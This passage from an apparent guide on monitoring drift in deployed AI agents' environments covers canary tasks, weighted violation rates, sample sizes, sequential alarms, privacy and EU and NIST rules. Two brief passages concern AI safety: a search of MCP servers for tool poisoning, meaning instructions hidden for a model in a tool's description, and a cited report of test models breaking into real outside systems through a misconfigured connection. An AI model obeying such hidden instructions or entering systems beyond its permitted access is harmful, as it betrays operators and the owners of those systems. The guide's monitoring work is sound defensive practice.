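The panel goes through the last two steps on schedule even if no hash has changed. Estimates for all 400 dependencies should use only these scheduled checks. Adding the extra checks that a changed hash triggers would overrepresent changed dependencies and make the environment look less stable than it is.

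The checks also need current data. After finding that the scanner had checked an old copy of the registry, Bharti changed it to reject any copy more than 24 hours old.

Fan and colleagues' benchmark provides a model for the audit. People checked 176 of its 880 pairs, drawn at random from each kind, including pairs without drift. They corrected details in 14 pairs, but none of the corrections changed whether a pair counted as drift. The 95% Wilson interval for the rate of such errors is 0 to 2.1%. An operator should likewise audit changes that raised no alarm, because auditing only the alarms measures precision but not recall.

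### Run canary tasks live and on replay

The operator runs a set of canary tasks on the live sites every day and on stored captures every week. If a task starts to fail on the live sites but still passes on the captures, a change in the sites is probably the cause. If it fails on both, the operator should first check the model and the agent's settings. To measure how much the model and the environment each contributed, the operator needs to run both the old and new models on both the old and new environments.

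### Five figures to report

| Figure | What to count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort change share | Dependencies that have changed at least once | All dependencies present at the start |
| Change rate by age | All changes, including repeats | Days of observation in each age group |
| Unobservable share | Dependencies that the operator could not check | All dependencies due for a check |
| Weighted violation rate | Calls to dependencies with a violated contract | All calls |
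| Canary success | Successful runs | All runs, including blocked ones |

The operator has to measure the cohort change share directly, since compounding a daily rate gave three times the true figure for the registry.

A server's age helps determine how often to check it for changes. Among the servers that Bharti followed from their first week to their tenth, the rate of description changes fell from 3.6 to 0.7 per 1,000 servers per day. At those rates, an agent using 20 new servers would encounter a changed description about every two weeks, and an agent using 20 older servers would encounter one about every ten weeks.

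The unobservable share indicates how far to trust the other figures. In Wang and colleagues' panel, it rose from 37.4% to 45.1% in a month.

### Weighting violations by use

Suppose the operator checks all 400 dependencies once and finds violated contracts in 10 of them, or 2.5%. That would be a poor guide to the agent's troubles if it uses some dependencies far more than others. Let wᵢ be the number of calls to dependency i, and let vᵢ be 1 if its contract is violated and 0 if not. The weighted violation rate is

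V = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose that the ten busiest dependencies take 60% of the calls and that 3 of the 10 violations are among them. The other 7 are among the 390 dependencies that share the remaining 40%. If calls are even within each group, then

V = (3/10 × 60%) + (7/390 × 40%) = 18.0% + 0.7% = 18.7%.

The weighted rate is more than seven times the simple share. In practice, the operator has the actual counts and doesn't need to assume that calls are evenly distributed.

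If some contracts could not be checked, the rate can only be given as a range. For example, if two more of the busiest dependencies are behind a login and each receives 6% of the calls, the rate is between 18.7% and 30.7%.

With a sample, the formula also has to allow for each dependency's chance of selection, πᵢ:

V = Σ (wᵢvᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (wᵢ/πᵢ).

Both sums now cover only the sampled dependencies. Dividing by πᵢ makes a dependency with a one-in-five chance of selection count for itself and four others like it. This weighting comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

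Suppose the agent makes 10,000 calls, and the operator checks the 88 dependencies in the sample. The ten busiest receive 6,000 calls, including 1,800 to the three with violated contracts. The other 78 receive 800 calls, including about 10 to the only one with a violated contract. Without the correction, the rate would be 1,810 out of 6,800, or 26.6%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents busy dependencies. The correction scales the 800 calls up to 4,000 and the 10 calls to about 51, so the rate becomes 1,851 out of 10,000, or 18.5%.

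Including all ten of the busiest dependencies makes this estimate much more reliable. If the operator instead drew all 88 dependencies at random from the 400, it would have a 47% chance of missing all three busy dependencies with violated contracts. With all ten included, one more violation among the other 78 would raise the estimate by only half a point.

The call counts should come from the period before the change. An agent may retry a broken tool ten times, which would inflate that tool's weight, or give up on a site that blocks it, which would reduce that site's weight to almost nothing.

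The number of calls to a dependency is also an imperfect measure of its importance. For each booking, an agent may load the search page 20 times and the payment page once, but a broken payment page stops every booking. The operator should therefore also report the share of past tasks that used at least one dependency with a violated contract.

### How many runs does it take to detect a fall?

Suppose canary success falls from 80% to 75%. The operator wants a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting this fall (the power). The number of independent runs needed in each period is approximately

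n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A single canary that runs three times a day would take a year to produce 1,090 runs, and the sites would probably change several times in that year. Twenty canaries would take 18 days. Larger falls require far fewer runs, with a fall from 80% to 50% requiring only about 40 in each period.

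These numbers are valid only if the runs are independent, but runs on the same site tend to succeed or fail together. If 20 runs share a site and the correlation between their results is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 7 independent runs.

Pairing can reduce the number of tasks needed. The operator runs the same set of varied tasks in both periods and counts only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose 10% of tasks go from success to failure and 5% go the other way, which gives the same fall of 5 points. About 470 tasks, each run once in each period, are then enough. If a task's two results were independent, 35% of tasks would change result and pairing would not reduce the number. Pairing therefore works best with tasks that the agent almost always passes or almost always fails.

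Wang and colleagues' panel shows how much pairing can help. Between October and November, 31 servers began to show support for the new connection method and 9 stopped. McNemar's test, which compares these two numbers, gives p = 0.0007. Treating the two months as separate samples of 1,000 would give a p-value of about 0.15. Servers with the same owner are still not independent after pairing, so the evidence for an increase is weaker than it would normally be with a p-value of 0.0007.

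### Alerts that allow for repeated testing

One reliable observation is enough to detect a violated contract, such as the disappearance of a software package that a skill requires, so no statistical test is needed. If the dependency is heavily used, the programme should alert the operator the same day. Canary success rates vary by chance, so detecting a real fall requires more evidence.

Weekly tests for a fall in the success rate create false alarms. If the true rate stays at 80% and the operator tests each week's new runs at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

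The betting method used to detect changed models also works for canaries. As before, the operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and raises an alarm if the total reaches 20. Each success multiplies the money by 0.75/0.80, or 0.9375, and each failure multiplies it by 0.25/0.20, or 1.25.

If the true success rate is still 80%, the average multiplier is 0.80 × 0.9375 + 0.20 × 1.25 = 1, so the bet is fair. The chance of a false alarm then stays at or below 5%, by a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939. If the success rate is 75% from the start, the alarm comes after a little over 400 runs on average, compared with about 40 if the rate is 50%.

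The method needs fewer than 1,090 runs partly because it treats the 80% baseline as exactly known. If the true baseline were 78%, the bet would favour a false alarm, and the chance of one would exceed one half over unlimited monitoring. Even with 1,000 baseline runs, the estimated baseline has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. A cautious operator can use the lower end of that range as the baseline for the bet, but detection will be slower.

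A long period without change also delays the alarm. After 1,000 runs at an 80% success rate, the money has typically shrunk to about a thousandth of a unit. If the success rate then fell to 50%, the alarm would take about 126 runs instead of 40. Starting a new bet each month avoids most of this delay, but allows up to one false alarm every 20 months on average.

With 20 canaries, each with its own bet, the operator can raise the threshold from 20 units to 400. Each canary then has at most a 1-in-400 chance of a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%.

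Choosing an analysis after seeing the data also produces false findings. Wang and colleagues set their main thresholds before the first round of requests. They also stored a hash of the script for their paired analysis before looking at any November results, so that others could verify it was unchanged. An operator can likewise set the alert rules in advance and store a hash of them.

### Costs, privacy and other people's servers

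Running the agent is likely to be the largest computing cost. At 50 cents a run, 20 canaries running three times a day would cost about $11,000 a year. The operator could run each canary once a day and add runs for any canary whose betting money starts to grow. The betting method allows this because its guarantee doesn't require a fixed schedule. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe also said that long agent tasks strain resources and that it is difficult to hire and train people to oversee monitoring.

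The logs can reveal a great deal about users. A page address may contain a surname and a booking reference, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help outsiders identify its users. For most of the programme, the operator needs only the dependency's name, the date, the hash and the number of calls, and can delete the rest after a short period. Hashing a passport number doesn't protect it, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. The operator should use a test account to capture pages behind a login, which also stops customers' names from changing the hash.

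Monitoring also uses other people's servers. Wang and colleagues paused for a second between requests to the same server and didn't call any tools. They labelled their requests as research but included no contact address or way to opt out, which they acknowledge limited what server owners could do. An operator should include both. Operators should take similar care with canaries, since an airline may hold a seat each time one reaches the payment page.

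If a site forbids automated visits, the operator should ask for permission or a test environment, and a person can read the site's terms. Without permission, the site counts as unobservable. Disguising the monitor as an ordinary customer would break the site's rule against automated visits, which the programme is supposed to track.

### What official bodies ask for

NIST's 2026 work describes the need for monitoring but sets no requirements for it. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers for their report, published in March. They divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The programme proposed here mainly covers the first two and part of compliance. It would not detect most attacks, or users who trust the agent too much.

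The report lists drift detection, performance baselines and thresholds for action as unsolved problems. It also leaves open how often to monitor, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" An operator therefore can't take a monitoring schedule or an acceptable error rate from the report.

NIST (2026) announced in June a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems for security. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

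Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires monitoring, but only by providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The article doesn't mention changes to websites or tools, though these could affect the performance that providers must track.

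The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the main rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under the 2027 date, while one that books flights probably isn't high-risk.

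It is less clear when Article 72 itself takes effect, because the postponement covers a different chapter of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the article as in force since 2 August 2026 for some product-related systems. But the rules that classify those systems as high-risk, and the requirements their providers would have to monitor, don't apply until 2028, so the article's practical effect before then is uncertain.

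Providers will also have to wait for detailed instructions. The European Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, but now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). One reason for the change, according to the amending law (EUR-Lex), is that providers should be able to tailor monitoring to their own organisation.

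Under the same law, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. When an airline or a job board redesigns its website, this changes the agent's environment but not the agent's design, so environmental drift alone would probably not end the exemption, even if it made the agent much less reliable.

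## What these measurements can and cannot show

An operator can accurately measure changes in an agent's environment and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. For each of the main cases, the table lists what researchers observed, what they inferred, and what their methods could not determine.

| Case | Observed | Inferred | Out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amos and colleagues | Archived privacy policies, at most two a year per site | How often sites update their policies, and the effect of the GDPR | What sites do with data |
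| Open Terms Archive | Selected text of terms, usually every 12 hours | When a company changed its terms, and how | Text outside the selection, and whether the company follows its terms |
| Wagner | Policies from 1996 to 2021, labelled by a program | Which data practices became more common | Practices that policies don't mention |
| Longpre and colleagues | robots.txt files and terms of service | How much training text sites restrict | Whether crawlers obey and whether sites block them |
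| Bharti and Kraishan | Entries in the MCP registry | How often tool servers change | What the tools do when an agent calls them |
| Wang and colleagues | Replies from 1,000 servers on two dates | Adoption of a new connection method | Servers behind a login, and changes between the dates |
| Fan and colleagues | Agent skills and the things they depend on | Which changes break a skill | Changes that no public source records |
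| *TimeWarp* | Agents on six versions of the same sites | The effect of a redesign on success | How often live sites change that much |
| Chen, Zaharia and Zou | Answers from two versions of each model | Changes in the models' behaviour | Why the behaviour changed |

Better methods can reduce archival bias and classifier error, but a company's policy still isn't evidence of what the company does, and a change to a page still isn't evidence of harm.

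### Written policies and actual practice

Amos and colleagues compared how often privacy policies mentioned tracking methods with other researchers' measurements of how often websites used them. The figures for cookies were close. But 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites used web beacons (tiny, usually invisible images that report a visit), while only 25.8% of policies mentioned them in 2019. Policies also greatly under-reported fingerprinting, which identifies a browser by its technical features, and the presence of outside companies such as Google and Facebook.

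The two beacon figures cover different sets of sites, so we can't tell from them which companies failed to disclose their tracking. Part of the gap between the figures may also be innocent, because about 20% of sites link from their own policy to another one that may describe the beacons. But even if all of those linked policies described beacons, and none of the linking sites' own policies did, the share of sites with disclosure would rise only to about 46%.

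Trends in the text may also reflect changes in what sites disclose rather than in what they do. Mentions of outside companies mostly increased, but the researchers couldn't tell whether sites were using more of these companies or disclosing more of the ones they already used. If an airline's terms first mention bot detection in June, the airline may have introduced it that month or years earlier.

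Tool descriptions have the same weakness. An operator has to call a tool to know what it does, so Bharti warns against assuming that servers with unchanged registry entries don't need testing.

### Does drift predict harm?

Research on other deployed AI systems shows that a large change in a model's inputs may not degrade its performance. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model that looks for tumours in tissue images. They kept the model fixed and gave it images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those at the three reference hospitals.

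By two measures, the images from both hospitals differed from the reference images about 25 times as much as reference images normally differ among themselves. By a third measure, the shift was about 130 times normal variation at the hospital with a Hamamatsu scanner and 270 times at the hospital with a Philips scanner. Yet the model's performance fell sharply only on the Hamamatsu images. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a tumour image as more suspicious than a normal one, dropped by about 0.25 on those images and rose slightly on the Philips images.

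The model's confidence was a better guide, falling at the first hospital and rising at the second. But although the researchers divided each hospital's images into 20 batches, this is still a comparison of only two hospitals. A model can also be confident when it is wrong.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a similar result for models that make predictions from tables of data. On four datasets, five standard detectors clearly flagged a shift even though accuracy had fallen by less than 4.84 percentage points, the paper's threshold for harm. An operator might still care about a four-point loss, so whether a shift counts as harmless depends on the threshold.

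Other studies found a closer link between drift and harm. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) examined hospital records from 2008 to 2019 and models that predicted deaths. Both the data and the models' performance divided into periods before and after the hospital adopted new diagnosis codes. The switch coincided with worse performance, but the study covered only one switch at one hospital.

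Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated the deployment of a similar model with records from seven Toronto hospitals. The shifts they detected generally coincided with lower performance, possibly because their detector compared the outputs of a prediction model rather than the raw records. The detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded a heart test, and it found the effect of COVID-19 only when the researchers looked at 14-day windows.

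The choice of performance measure also matters. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to identify patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that its accuracy was 89.9% for both the 2016 and the 2020 scores, while its precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, with about 18,000 more false positives. Accuracy barely changed because most patients were low-risk and the algorithm classified them correctly.

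Missing data and delays may be more useful warnings of worse agent performance than the size of a change in the environment. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in one organisation and found that changes in the availability and timing of data were more strongly associated with worse performance than changes in the patients were. For an agent, the equivalents would be failed page loads and slow tools, although nobody has shown that the result applies to agents.

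### Alarms for harmful changes only

An operator can also monitor errors directly and ignore changes that don't increase them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. Measure the model's error rate under normal conditions and choose how much of an increase to tolerate.
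2. At regular steps, have people check a few new results and have another model judge many more.
3. Use the human checks to correct the other model's bias.
4. Calculate a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began. Raise an alarm if it exceeds the upper bound on the normal error plus the tolerance.

If the normal error rate is at most 12% and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm sounds only when the lower bound passes 17%. A redesign that does not change the error rate does not trigger the alarm, however different the pages look.

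The drawback is that the alarm comes late. In one experiment, a language model began receiving harder questions at step 200. Its average error passed the limit at step 280, but the alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 when only human checks were used. The average includes all the good results from before the change, so a long successful period slows detection.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes methods that need no human checks, including one that trains a separate model to estimate errors. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods rely on assumptions that are hard to verify. Canary tasks avoid this problem because the operator already knows the correct outcome, but they measure harm only on the tasks they cover.

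### When a causal claim is justified

If an operator watches 400 dependencies and they change as often as entries in the MCP registry, about six will change on a typical day. Almost any fall in an agent's success will therefore coincide with some change, so the coincidence alone is very weak evidence that the change caused the fall.

Suppose Example Air redesigns its booking form on 10 June, and the operator has these results from the same model and settings:

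| Test | Before 10 June | After 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries on Example Air's live site | 90% | 60% |
| Canaries on other airlines' live sites | 88% | 86% |
| Example Air canaries on stored pages | 90% | 64% |

Success on Example Air fell by 30 points, while success on the other sites fell by 2. If Example Air would otherwise have followed the same trend, something specific to it caused about 28 points of the fall. In the replay, the stored pages alone caused a fall of 26 points. With enough runs to rule out chance, the operator can reasonably claim that the new pages caused most of the fall.

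For this claim to hold, the operator should identify the redesign from the captures before looking for a fall in success, or at least not search hundreds of changes for one whose date matches the fall. The other airlines must also not have been affected by the same change. If all the airlines use one network company and it starts blocking agents on 10 June, success will fall at all of them and the comparison will not show the effect.

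The replay also has to include whatever changed, and stored pages don't reproduce a site's block on agents. Even a successful replay is evidence against the new pages as a whole, not a particular button. To test the button, the operator would have to put the old button back in a copy of the new page and run the agent again.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) apply a related approach to ordinary prediction models. They reproduce an observed shift on older data with known answers and measure its effect. They separate population changes from faults in the data supply because both can produce the same shift, but an operator can repair only the faults. In experiments with simulated faults, this separation generally improved their estimates.

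A plausible cause failed such a test in the case of the veterans' algorithm. Many of the algorithm's inputs shifted during the pandemic, and Kolla and colleagues list them as contributors to its loss of precision. But when they retrained the algorithm without those inputs, precision fell just as much.

A simpler explanation for nearly all of the fall in precision is that a smaller share of patients were hospitalised or died: 2.97% in the last year, down from 3.76% in the first. The algorithm flags the riskiest 10% of patients every year, and it caught about 48% of hospitalisations and deaths in both years. If it caught 48.4% of them at the lower rate, its precision would be 0.484 × 2.97 / 10, or 14.4%, which is very close to the 14.3% that the researchers measured.

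### Finding nothing in 1,000 checks

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 randomly chosen, independent tool calls and finds no violated contracts. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. The operator can therefore rule out rates much above 0.3%, but not 0.3% itself, and at that rate an agent that makes 10,000 calls a month would encounter about 30 violations a month on average.

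For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 checks that find no violations. The bound also assumes that the checks detect every violation present. If they detect only 76% of violations, the best recall that Fan and colleagues reported, the bound for 1,000 checks rises to about 0.4%.

A rare failure can cost more overall than a common one. If 10% of calls fail and each failure costs £1, the average cost is 10 pence a call. If 0.1% of calls send a passport number to a stranger and each leak costs £10,000, the average cost is £10 a call. A random sample large enough to measure the common failures could easily contain no leaks, so the operator should check every call that carries sensitive data and sample the rest.

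Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 MCP servers for tool poisoning, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside a tool's description. The search found none, and Kraishan gives an upper bound of 0.027%, or about four servers. That bound accounts only for chance in sampling. The greater uncertainty comes from another 7,290 servers that had no code Kraishan could scan, and from the scanner's reliance on known patterns, which a careful attacker could avoid. Kraishan therefore concludes only that obvious poisoning is rare.

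### Different content for monitors and users

A site may show a monitor, a canary and a customer's agent three different pages, even if it refuses no visitors and has no regional versions.

Many companies test a new design on a small share of visitors first. If a site shows a new form to 5% of visitors, chosen afresh at each visit, there is a 36% chance that 20 captures will all miss it. If the site instead permanently assigns each account to one version, a canary that always uses the same test account may never encounter the new form, however often it runs.

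Using several accounts helps, and so does comparing the hashes of pages from customers' tasks with those from the monitor. If the hashes differ, the monitor's copy doesn't represent what the agent received. A site could also recognise a canary that searches for the same route every day and never pays. A canary that stops at the payment page can't detect a booking that the airline accepts and later cancels.

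### When the baseline is wrong

Drift is measured against a baseline, so it doesn't include faults that were present from the start. If a fare tool has always left out tax, its prices will be wrong even though every later capture matches the first. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's models, whose instructions described a simulation, broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The fault was in the setup, so a comparison with the first day would not have revealed it.

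Checks can also start from a bad baseline, as Bharti's scanner did when it assessed an old copy of the registry. Zhang and colleagues' proposed method assumes that the model performed acceptably when monitoring began.

The measured drift can also depend on the choice of baseline. The veterans' algorithm lost 4.0 percentage points of precision from 2016 to 2020, but only 1.4 from 2019 to 2020. If precision had stayed at 18.3%, there would have been no drift, even though more than four in five flagged patients would have neither been hospitalised nor died within 90 days.

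Before storing the first capture as a baseline, the operator should check it against an independent source. For the travel agent, a person could make one booking by hand, compare the final price with the one the tool returned, and read the airline's current terms. The operator should also confirm that the agent can reach only the systems it is supposed to use.
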